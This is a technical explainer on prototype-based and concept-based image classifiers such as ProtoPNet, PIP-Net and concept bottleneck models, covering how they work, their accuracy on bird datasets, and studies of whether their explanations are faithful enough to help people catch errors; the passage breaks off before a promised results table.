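# Prototype-based and concept-based image classifiers, and whether their explanations support human oversight

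## What these classifiers are and what overseeing them involves

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a species of bird or a grade of arthritis. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which ordinarily output a class and a probability but no reasons. Prototype-based and concept-based classifiers are neural networks built so that every prediction comes with reasons a person can read. A prototype-based classifier displays the parts of the image that resemble parts of its training images. A concept-based classifier first estimates whether the image contains named attributes, such as "striped wing" or "irregular border", and then predicts the class from those estimates.

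Researchers developed both designs partly in the hope that people could supervise a classifier better if they saw its reasons. A doctor who sees why a program graded an x-ray as severe arthritis might notice that the reason is wrong, then correct the grade or have the program repaired. Whether this happens depends on how the classifiers work and what people do with the explanations.

### From pixels to a class

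A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes about 150,000 numbers. A Stanford course page describes the network as a series of functions that turn these numbers into class probabilities. The functions contain values called parameters, which training adjusts using many labelled images so that the network's outputs move closer to the labels.

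Most of the functions apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the output of one such function, or layer, as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the detectors. In the bird classifier from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), the last cube has 7 by 7 positions and 128, 256 or 512 detectors. Each of the 49 positions holds one number per detector. Together these numbers form a latent vector, which encodes what the network found in that region of the photograph. The space of all such vectors is the latent space, and the network uses distance in it to measure similarity.

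An ordinary classifier condenses the cube into a single vector for the whole image. In an example from a University of Washington lecture by Farhadi and Pratt (2026), that vector has 4,096 numbers. For each class $k$, the last layer multiplies the numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score $s_k$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities: $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$.

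Anyone with the model can print all 4,096 numbers in this calculation. But the numbers have no labels to show what they represent, and a person can't tell from reading them why the network chose one sparrow species over another.

### One sparrow, three explanations

Suppose the photograph shows a clay-coloured sparrow, the bird Chen and colleagues use to introduce their method. There are three common ways to explain the classification.

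A heatmap colours the regions of the photograph that mattered most to the prediction. *Grad-CAM* (2016) is a widely used method for making one. It calculates how much the predicted class's score would change if each value in the last cube changed slightly. The software turns these rates of change (gradients) into a coarse map and lays it over the photograph. Chen and colleagues point out that class activation maps, a closely related method, usually colour the entire bird. Researchers call these explanations post-hoc because the software makes the map after the network has made its prediction, and the map doesn't affect that prediction.

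A prototype explanation pairs parts of the photograph with parts of training images. ProtoPNet, a network by Chen and colleagues, stores learned vectors called prototypes, each tied to a patch of a training image. It compares the latent vectors of the sparrow photograph with every prototype. The bird's head scores 3.954 for similarity to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow from the training set, and 1.447 for similarity to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The class score is a weighted sum of such similarities, so the explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction.

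A concept explanation is a list of attributes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe a network that first predicts a value for each human-specified concept, then predicts the class from those values alone. For the sparrow, the list might be "cone-shaped beak: 0.97, striped wing: 0.91, striped chest: 0.08" (invented numbers). Here too the explanation is a stage of the computation, and a person can edit it. If they change a value, the network recalculates the class.

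Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, showed 20 users of the bird identification app Merlin all three formats and a fourth made of similar training photographs. Their captions give a fair idea of what readers are meant to believe about each format. The heatmap caption presented the red regions as the model's evidence for the species. The prototype caption described the boxed regions as ones the model considered similar to parts of photographs of that species it had seen before. The concept caption presented the listed concepts as evidence for or against the species.

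The format of an explanation does not determine whether it is part of the classifier's computation. Concept-based explanations can also be post-hoc. Koh and colleagues cite earlier methods for finding concepts in the hidden layers of a network that has already been trained. Prototypical-part networks and concept bottleneck models, by contrast, use their prototypes or concepts to classify the image.

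### The birds in the evidence

The sparrows come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset used in much of the research on these classifiers. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about 60 for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*) collected the images from Flickr and paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to filter and label them. The workers marked the positions of 15 body parts and answered questions about 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 attributes.

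CUB suits research on explainable classifiers because its species are hard to tell apart, some even for expert birdwatchers, so an explanation can point out differences that people might miss. Birds also have parts that a prototype can match, and the dataset's attribute labels supply ready-made concepts. According to Kim and colleagues, a large proportion of explanation methods for computer vision were developed on bird classification with CUB. Classifiers have also become much more accurate at this task. The 2011 baseline named the species correctly in 10.3% of uncropped photographs, and Chen and colleagues reached 80.8% by combining three of their networks.

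The dataset has weaknesses that matter for later results. Wah and colleagues warned that part and attribute labels are more subject to error and personal judgement than class labels. Koh and colleagues found the attributes so noisy that they kept only 112 and set each by majority vote within a species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. A concept label in their version therefore describes the species and may be false of the individual bird in the picture. Caltech warns that some CUB images also appear in ImageNet, the large collection on which many networks, including ProtoPNet's, are first trained, so a test photograph may not be new to the network. Misidentifying a bird also harms nobody, whereas the argument for these models is mostly about decisions that can harm people.

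### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known version of that argument. Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who helped design ProtoPNet, calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for people to understand or is a trade secret. Developers usually add a second model to explain the first. Rudin thinks this is a mistake in medicine, criminal justice and other fields where errors can ruin lives, and that developers should instead build models whose workings people can follow.

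Rudin's main argument concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the original model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model's outputs may be unfaithful, since two models can reach the same answers from different features. Heatmaps also leave out what the network did with the region it used. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps that look nearly the same, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

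Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability, though developers often defend black boxes as more accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses more than 130 factors, but on data from one Florida county it did about as well as a three-rule list based on age, sex and prior offences. Rudin expects such cases because a finite dataset usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and the larger that set of models, the more likely it is to include one that people can understand. Her example for images is ProtoPNet, which on cropped CUB photographs was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and slightly more accurate with two of the six underlying networks. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions,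 nobody should deploy a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

The accuracy claim does not always hold. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared models by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The black box scored 0.917, an interpretable additive model 0.900, and a predictor reconstructed from post-hoc explanations 0.895. The explanations therefore carried almost as much information about the task as the interpretable model did. This is good evidence that post-hoc explanations are informative, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a reconstruction can predict well while relying on features that the black box did not use.

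*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) questions whether faithfulness should matter so much. Human experts also give reasons that do not match the process behind their judgements, and people rely on them anyway. The paper cites an experiment in which heatmaps raised the accuracy of radiologists working with a black box by 4.7 percentage points. If an unfaithful explanation can help, a faithful one might not, so its value to a doctor has to be measured.

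In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write that interpretable models let users decide whether to trust them, which may lead to distrust as well as trust. They also consider interpretability probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions and for outputs that a person can check or change afterwards, such as an outline of the heart's chambers on a scan.

### What an overseer may want to do

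European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing risk, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. They distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone halts or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system. Overseeing an image classifier involves three tasks.

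An overseer may want to catch a wrong prediction. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails to detect a bird's striped chest and so predicts the wrong species. A user who sees "striped chest" greyed out beside a photograph of a bird with obvious stripes has grounds to reject the prediction.

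Next, the overseer may want to correct that one prediction. In the same example, the user switches "striped chest" on, and the model recalculates and predicts the right species. The user could also ignore the model and write down the right species, which needs no special design but does require knowing the species.

Finally, the overseer may want to correct the model. If it repeatedly misses striped chests, correcting each error by hand wastes time, and a developer has to change the detector or the training data. The overseer often has neither the access nor the skills to do this.

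### From explanation to control

According to Bogani and colleagues, the usual assumption is that explanations help with these tasks because seeing the concepts helps users identify cases where the model got a concept wrong, and so rely on the model appropriately. The full argument that explanations support control has five premises.

1. **The explanation reports what the model computed.** If the screen shows a match between two heads, or an undetected striped chest, the class score really did depend on it.
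2. **The person reads the explanation correctly.** The user understands "striped chest" as the pattern the detector responds to, or sees in two matched patches the likeness that produced the high score. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, use the term "semantic-pixel gap" for the distance a reader has to cross between image regions and the things they depict.
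3. **Explanations of wrong predictions look different from explanations of right ones.** When the model errs, something on the screen is visibly off, such as a missing attribute that anyone can see in the photograph.
4. **The person acts on the difference.** The user rejects the prediction, edits a concept or reports a fault. Some of the Merlin users told Kim and colleagues that they would grow sceptical if the app listed a long beak on a bird without one, or matched regions that did not look alike to them.
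5. **The action improves the result.** The replacement answer is better than the one it replaces, or the repaired model makes fewer mistakes on new images.

Gaube and colleagues name similar conditions for error detection in general: errors that people can detect, overseers who can identify them, and interventions that work. An engineer can test without users whether an explanation matches the classifier's computation. Testing whether people understand the explanation, notice when it is wrong and respond requires an experiment with people, preferably those who would oversee the classifier.

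## How a prototype-based classifier works

Most prototype-based image classifiers descend from ProtoPNet. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers from the line of research that ProtoPNet started, 42 of them about images. The models in these papers differ in what a prototype is, what stops one prototype from duplicating another, and how many prototypes a person has to read.

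### From patches to a class score

ProtoPNet's convolutional layers turn a bird photograph into 49 latent vectors, one for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid. The network also stores 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of the 200 species in CUB. A prototype has as many numbers as a latent vector, so the network can measure the distance between the two. For a latent vector $z$ and a prototype $p_j$, it computes the squared distance $d^2 = \|z - p_j\|^2$, which is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. It then converts the distance into a similarity:

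$$\log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the two vectors are identical. Similarity is highest at distance zero and falls towards zero as the vectors move apart.

Each prototype therefore has 49 similarities to the photograph, one per cell. The network keeps only the largest:

$$g_j = \max_{z} \log\frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

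A head prototype can match a head anywhere in the picture, and the location of the match does not affect the score. The last layer multiplies each similarity $g_j$ by a weight $w_{kj}$ and adds up the results, so the score for class $k$ is $s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, g_j$. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in an ordinary classifier.

Suppose a toy version of the network knows two species and has two prototypes for each. The distances below are invented.

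| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 0.1 | 2.398 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 1 | 0.693 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 1 | 0.693 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 5 | 0.182 |

If each prototype counts with weight 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.091 and Brewer's sparrow 0.875. Softmax gives the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of 90%. The head match accounts for most of that, because the logarithm makes similarity rise steeply as the distance approaches zero. Cutting the squared distance from 5 to 1 adds 0.51 to a similarity, while cutting it from 1 to 0.1 adds 1.70. The real sparrow's similarity of 3.954 to the clay-coloured head corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.02, and its similarity of 1.447 to the Brewer's head corresponds to about 0.31.

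### Training the prototypes

Chen and colleagues start with convolutional layers already trained to recognise everyday objects, add randomly placed prototypes, and train the network in three repeatable stages.

In the first stage they adjust the convolutional layers and the prototypes together and leave the last layer alone. Its weights start at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class, so looking like a Brewer's sparrow counts against being a clay-coloured one. (With these weights the toy scores become 2.65 and −0.67.) Training minimises a loss with three parts:

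$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

CrsEnt is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The other two parts shape the latent space. Write $P_{y_i}$ for the prototypes that belong to the class of training image $i$, and let $z$ range over that image's patches. Then

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \|z - p_j\|^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \|z - p_j\|^2.$$

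The clustering term falls when every training image has at least one patch close to at least one prototype of its own species. The separation term carries a minus sign, so it falls when the image's patches move away from the prototypes of other species. Neither term compares two prototypes of the same species, which turned out to be a serious weakness. All ten clay-coloured sparrow prototypes could settle on the same wing bar, and the loss would not penalize the duplication.

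The second stage is projection. The software replaces each prototype with the nearest latent vector from any training image of the same class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \|z - p_j\|$$

Here $Z_j$ is the set of all patches in all training images of the prototype's class.

In the third stage, Chen and colleagues refit only the last layer. They penalise the absolute size of the weights connecting each prototype to classes other than its own, which pushes these weights from their initial value of −0.5 towards zero. They do this to limit explanations of the form "this is a Brewer's sparrow because it doesn't look like a clay-coloured one".

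### Why projection matters

Before projection, a prototype is a point in latent space learned during training, and it may not correspond to any patch in a real photograph. Displaying the nearest training patch would therefore only approximate the prototype. Projection sets the prototype equal to the latent vector of one patch in one training photograph. When ProtoPNet then matches a sparrow's head to a head from the training set, the class score depends on the distance between the vectors for those two regions. The explanation "this looks like that" is faithful in this sense, though a person comparing the two patches may not see the likeness.

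The box drawn around a prototype is still somewhat approximate, because the software enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values.

Moving 2,000 prototypes could also ruin the trained classifier. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction will not change if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class has a large enough lead. The lead must be at least $2m\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where $m$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far they move. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is at least about 13.9 points. That is more than twice the 6.5 points added by a strong match, such as the head of a red-bellied woodpecker in one of their examples. The theorem also assumes cross-class weights of exactly zero.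 I would put more trust in measurements of accuracy before and after projection. For at least one later model, ProtoTree, accuracy barely changed, from 82.19% before to 82.20% after.

### A decision tree of prototypes

A person would have to look at 2,000 comparisons to account fully for a ProtoPNet prediction. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, cut this number with ProtoTree, a model that arranges prototypes in a binary decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype. If $d$ is the distance from the prototype to the closest patch of the image, the image goes right with weight $e^{-d}$ and left with weight $1 - e^{-d}$. A distance of 0.1 sends 90% of the weight right, and a distance of 2 sends 14%. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities, and the prediction is their average over all leaves, weighted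 by how much weight reaches each leaf.

A tree of height 9 starts with 511 prototypes. After training, most leaves either clearly favor one species or give nearly equal probabilities to all 200. Removing the leaves with nearly equal probabilities leaves about 202 prototypes. The software can then follow only the most probable path instead of averaging over all the leaves. Both methods give the same answer on 99.9% of test images, and the path has 8.3 decisions on average. In one example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by its red chest, its black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. ProtoPNet's training discourages using the absence of a feature as evidence, but a tree has to use it.

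The short path makes some mistakes easy to see. The path for a white-breasted nuthatch includes a patch of sky, and another tree separates grey catbirds from black terns by a green leaf. But Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the root were sometimes hard to interpret, probably because one patch has to split a large, varied group of species.

### Sparse scores and self-supervised patches

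Even a small set of prototypes can be hard to interpret if one prototype represents unrelated things. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with cartoon children who are happy when the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network that learns only from the labels "happy" and "sad" may put suns and dogs close together in latent space and represent both with one prototype. The network would classify the pictures correctly, but nobody could say what the prototype meant.

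PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it learns the classes. The software makes two altered copies of a training image, for example by changing the colours, and trains the network to assign corresponding patches in the two copies to the same prototype. This training is self-supervised, meaning that it uses the images without their labels. A network could do this by assigning every patch to one prototype, so a second loss term requires each prototype to appear in every batch of images.

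In PIP-Net, each prototype is one channel of the network's final feature map, rather than a stored vector to which the model measures distances. A softmax at every position makes the channels' values add up to 1, so that each patch belongs mostly to one prototype. A prototype's presence score, between 0 and 1, is the largest value in its channel across the image. Training then fits a scoring sheet, in which each class score is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by a nonnegative weight. More than 99% of the weights end up at zero.

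On CUB, the PIP-Net built on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a 2022 convolutional network, uses 495 prototypes. An average prediction involves ten of them, four of which count towards the predicted species. An image that matches no prototypes scores near zero for every class, so the model can withhold a prediction. A PIP-Net trained on pets, with a threshold that accepted 95% of cat and dog photographs, accepted 0.9% of car photographs but 12.9% of bird photographs.

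Nauta and colleagues also measured purity, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that contain the same labelled body part. On test images it was 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.14 for ProtoTree and 0.93 for PIP-Net. ProtoTree's explanations were short, but its prototypes rarely stood for one body part. Part of PIP-Net's advantage comes from its newer underlying network, since a version built on ResNet-50, which is closer to what the older models used, scored 0.65.

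### Several patches for one prototype

Even a pure prototype is ambiguous, because a patch with a red throat might stand for the colour, the shape or the texture. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) address this in *This Looks Like Those* with ProtoConcepts, which replaces the single point in latent space with a ball. Every patch inside the ball receives the same similarity. All the training patches in it therefore illustrate the prototype equally well, so the screen can display several of them and no projection is necessary.

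For male ruby-throated hummingbirds, ProtoPNet displayed one patch with a red throat. The corresponding ball in ProtoConcepts held patches that suggested a broader feature, the grey head and its transition to the body. In a small user study, participants tried to identify which of two species the model had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet.

Ma and colleagues delete any ball that contains no training patch, so too small a radius can remove many prototypes and reduce accuracy. With a starting radius of 4.0, only about 61 of 202 prototypes remained and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.5%. At 4.5, about 188 remained and accuracy was 85.2%. If the radius is too large, the balls include patches that have little in common.

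### Prototypes on vision transformers

The models described so far use convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into squares, represents each as a vector called a patch token, and updates every token using information from all the others. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) builds on DINO transformers, which learn from unlabelled images and whose tokens already distinguish parts of objects quite well.

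This makes it possible to find prototypes by clustering. For each species, the software collects the tokens that belong to the bird rather than the background, then sorts them into a fixed number of groups. The groups are roughly equal in size, which stops one conspicuous part from taking up every prototype. Each prototype is the running average of its group. Zhu and colleagues then freeze the prototypes and train a few added transformer layers to move each token closer to its own prototype and further from the others of that species. Averaging ties the prototypes less closely to the training images, because an average of many tokens will not usually equal any one of them.

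### Prototype collapse

Zhu and colleagues were responding to prototype collapse, a fault they saw in earlier networks where several prototypes match much the same part of an image. In one of their examples, three of the four most active prototypes covered overlapping regions near a bird's wing, and none covered the legs or tail. This can mislead an overseer, because five matched patches look like five separate reasons to believe a prediction even when they all reflect the same evidence.

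Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute duplicate prototypes to the classification loss. Late in training, cross-entropy tends to pull the latent vectors of each class towards their average, an effect known as neural collapse. Prototypes that move towards those vectors end up at the same point. Earlier designers added loss terms that penalise similar prototypes, but Jia and colleagues argue that the classification loss can outweigh these penalties.

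The AMP model prevents prototypes of the same class from being identical by requiring them to have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. If a class's prototypes are the columns of a matrix $U$, this means $U^\top U = I$. Training keeps $U$ within the set of all matrices that meet this condition, called the Stiefel manifold. Each prototype also has a weight that training can reduce to exactly zero, so simple classes can use fewer prototypes.

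Removing the right-angle constraint lowered accuracy on CUB from 88.4% to 85.2% and lowered consistency, a measure of whether a prototype lands on the same body part in different images, from 76.8 to 65.0. This is good evidence that the constraint helps, but the theory behind it can describe only a tendency. If every patch of a species really had the same latent vector, the network could not distinguish a head from a wing, however the prototypes were arranged. Right angles also don't guarantee that prototypes match different places in the image, since one latent vector can activate two perpendicular prototypes. AMP needs two further loss terms to concentrate each prototype on a small region and keep the regions apart.

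*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) does not learn its prototypes. Each class receives five fixed axes of the latent space, and training only adjusts the network so that images of a class line up with its axes. As in PIP-Net, a softmax is applied across the channels at each position in the image, so a higher value in one channel means lower values in the others. The class target lies midway between the five axes, so evidence spread evenly over them scores $\sqrt{5}$ times as high as the same amount of evidence on one axis. The whole network trains in one stage with the ordinary classification loss.

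To measure collapse, Carretero and colleagues count how many different grid cells the prototypes of a class peak in. Their score is 0% if every prototype peaks in its own cell and 100% if all peak in the same one. On CUB, the score was 1.7% with the softmax and 77.3% without it, so without it the five prototypes of a class shared about two cells on average. But two neighbouring cells on the same wing count as different, so a low score doesn't prove that the prototypes found different body parts.

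Accuracy does not reliably reveal collapse. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, OPAL without the softmax had a collapse score of 93.2%, but its accuracy was also 93.2%, slightly higher than the full model's 92.8%. A developer choosing between them by accuracy alone would have picked the version with redundant explanations.

These remedies also change what the patch shown in an explanation represents. AMP looks up a training patch that responds strongly to a prototype, and OPAL displays regions from other images that activate the same channel. In both cases the patch is an example of what the prototype responds to, whereas in ProtoPNet the network compared the new image with the patch itself.

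### Accuracy against ordinary networks

The table compares prototype models with ordinary versions of the same underlying network on cropped CUB photographs. The ordinary network's score listed beside PIP-Net comes from Carretero and colleagues. Ma and colleagues took their score for the ordinary network from the original ProtoPNet paper.

| Model | Year | Underlying network | With prototypes | Ordinary network |
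|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2019 | ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ProtoPNet with ProtoConcepts | 2023 | DenseNet-161 | 80.7% | 82.2% |
| PIP-Net | 2023 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| AMP | 2026 | ResNet-50 | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| OPAL | 2026 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | 84.2% |

ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy in 2020, compared with 87.5% for the best ordinary network reported in the same paper. Five ProtoTrees together reached 87.2%, but the reader then has five paths to follow.

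The early accuracy penalty of a few points has disappeared on this dataset, but comparisons between rows are unreliable. ProtoTree appeared to beat ProtoPNet by 3 points, but its network was first trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, while ProtoPNet's was first trained on everyday objects. When Jia and colleagues gave ProtoPNet larger images and a network first trained on iNaturalist, it scored 84.0%.

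The ordinary networks may also have been less accurate than they could be. In the OPAL experiments, the ordinary ConvNeXt-Base scored 82.1% on CUB, less than the much smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny, which suggests that the shared training recipe did not suit the larger network. AMP still scored slightly lower than PMG, a black-box network designed to tell similar species apart (88.4% versus 89.2%).

Results on birds may not carry over to more varied images. On 158 classes from ImageNet, PIP-Net reached 85% and an ordinary ConvNeXt 91%, although Nauta and colleagues had not tuned PIP-Net for that dataset.

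## What a prototype match does and does not show

When ProtoPNet pairs a sparrow's head with a head from its training set, the phrase "this looks like that" combines three claims: that the latent vectors of the two regions are close, that the highlighted pixels are the ones that produced the match, and that a person comparing the pictures would see the likeness the network measured.

The class scores depend on the distances between vectors, so a strong match means that the vectors are close. But a classifier only needs a photograph to be closer to the prototypes of the right class than to the others, even if it is not very close to any of them. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, trained TesNet, a relative of ProtoPNet, on seven groups of cats, dogs and similar animals, with one prototype for each group. It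 was about 88% accurate, but the matched regions looked very little like the prototypes.

### Close vectors and visible likeness

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a match makes sense to people only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when people see them as similar. They tested both directions of this condition on ProtoPNet, using the CUB bird images.

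Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether patches with close vectors always look alike. They took photographs that the network classified correctly and altered some of the pixels by at most 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, too little for a person to notice. They used software to find alterations that would make a prototype match the wrong part of the bird. In one example, a head prototype matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, and the network still classified the species correctly. They then tried to move any of the five strongest matches in each of 200 photographs, and succeeded with 99.5% of the photographs for a network built on ResNet-18 and 93.0% for one built on ResNet-34.

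Such noise has to be made deliberately, so these rates do not measure how often ordinary matches are misleading. Training the network on images with similar noise, a standard defence, reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

The other half of the condition can fail without an attacker. JPEG compression shrinks image files and leaves traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed all photographs of those species to 20% quality, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. A dataset collected from two sources, such as two hospitals with different scanners, could have a similar flaw.

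They then gave the network test photographs of the compressed species, each with and without compression. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but in the examples they show, removing the compression sharply lowered the similarity to the strongest prototype, and other prototypes replaced it at the top of the list.

Accuracy also fell sharply without the compression. Three networks scored between 80.2% and 82.1% on test photographs compressed in the same way as the training set, better than the same designs trained on ordinary photographs (75.8% to 79.6%). On the original test photographs, the three networks scored between 44.8% and 49.6%. If they still identified about 80% of the species whose photographs were never compressed, they identified only 10% to 20% of the others once the compression traces were gone. The networks had evidently learned to use compression to narrow down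 the species. Their explanations did not reveal this, since they still paired a patch of one bird with a patch of another.

Compressing random training images, regardless of species, partly fixed the problem. Accuracy on the original photographs returned to between 76.3% and 77.7%, and the similarities became less erratic. But a developer has to know about a misleading cue before training the network to ignore it. PIP-Net's self-supervised training is more general, but it too covers only the kinds of alteration that developers apply to the copied photographs.

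Everyday edits can also change the matches. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, and two of ProtoPNet's three closest prototypes belonged to other species. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) showed that people with access to a model can deliberately make its prototypes misleading.

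### Colour, shape or texture

Even when two patches look alike, a person can't tell whether colour, shape or texture produced the score. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, developed a way to find out. Their software makes five altered versions of a photograph, each with a change to one characteristic: hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture. To change the shape, for instance, it warps the image with a gentle wave, and to change the texture it smooths away fine detail. It then measures how much each change lowers the similarity to a prototype at the same location:

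$$\phi = g - \hat{g}$$

Here $g$ is the similarity for the original photograph and $\hat{g}$ is the similarity for the altered one. A large drop from $g$ to $\hat{g}$ means the characteristic mattered to the match. To describe a prototype in general, the software averages the drops over all training images, giving more weight to images that matched the prototype strongly.

The result was what a person would guess for many prototypes, but some were misleading. One displayed webbed feet, but hue mattered most and shape mattered very little. The birds of other species that matched it best had red feet. Another displayed a red eye but also matched birds with black eyes, because it responded to dark and light stripes around the eye. An overseer who saw the red eye matched to a black one might wrongly conclude that the model had made a mistake.

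Nobody has an independent record of what a prototype stands for, so Nauta and colleagues could only compare their scores with the photographs that matched best. The alterations also overlap, since smoothing the texture can soften shapes. The method gives people more to read as well, because 2,000 prototypes and five characteristics produce 10,000 scores for every photograph.

### Whether the highlighted pixels produced the match

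When the software enlarges ProtoPNet's similarity map to draw a box, it treats each cell's score as if it came only from the 32-by-32-pixel square beneath that cell. But every convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so by the last layer a cell's vector depends on a much larger area, called its receptive field, which may be the entire photograph. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of this field but never uses it.

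They compared the enlarged maps with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), a method that traces a similarity score backwards through the layers to the pixels that contributed to it. For each method, they blacked out the pixels it marked as most important, up to 2% of the photograph, and measured what fraction of the similarity remained. A fraction near 0 means the similarity depended on the marked pixels, and a fraction of 1 means blacking them out made no difference.

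For the patches that ProtoTree matched in test photographs of birds, the enlarged map scored 0.95, hardly better than random pixels at 0.98, while PRP scored 0.65 (lower is better). ProtoPNet's enlarged maps did better, scoring 0.71, compared with 0.93 for random pixels and 0.61 for PRP. One likely reason is that ProtoPNet's photographs were cropped closely around the bird, so a misplaced box still tends to land on it.

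Marking the wrong pixels can make a sound model look biased. With enlarged maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its matched patches lay almost entirely on the background. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%. Some of the sky and leaves in ProtoTree's explanations may therefore appear because the visualization marked the wrong pixels, even though the tree didn't rely on them.

*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a longer version of the same study, cites evidence that bad boxes can also hide a network's reliance on an irrelevant mark, such as a watermark. TesNet, ProtoPool and two other models reuse ProtoPNet's code for drawing boxes, so they could have the same fault.

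PRP also has limits. For ProtoTree's prototypes, Xu-Darme and colleagues had to black out about 7% of the image to remove four-fifths of the similarity, so a small patch leaves out much of what the match depended on. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that PRP tends to pick out nearby edges. For one prototype that showed the back of a merganser's head, PRP highlighted the beaks of the matching birds.

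A box can be in the right place and still omit pixels that affected the score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this spatial misalignment. They define it as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that someone could cause by editing only the pixels outside the highlighted region:

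$$\Delta = \max_{\bar{x}} \|\text{sim}(p, f(x)) - \text{sim}(p, f(\bar{x}))\|$$

In this formula, $x$ is the photograph, $\bar{x}$ is any version of it edited only outside the region, $f$ is the network up to its latent vectors, and $p$ is the prototype. If nothing outside the region matters, $\Delta$ is zero.

Software searched for edits outside the box that would weaken the strongest match in each CUB test photograph. Each model was also retrained to make its matches less sensitive to such edits. The retraining hid random rectangles of the training images and, for every model except TesNet, penalised any difference between the similarity map of the full image and that of the highlighted region alone. The table gives the average loss of similarity and the accuracy before and after the edits.

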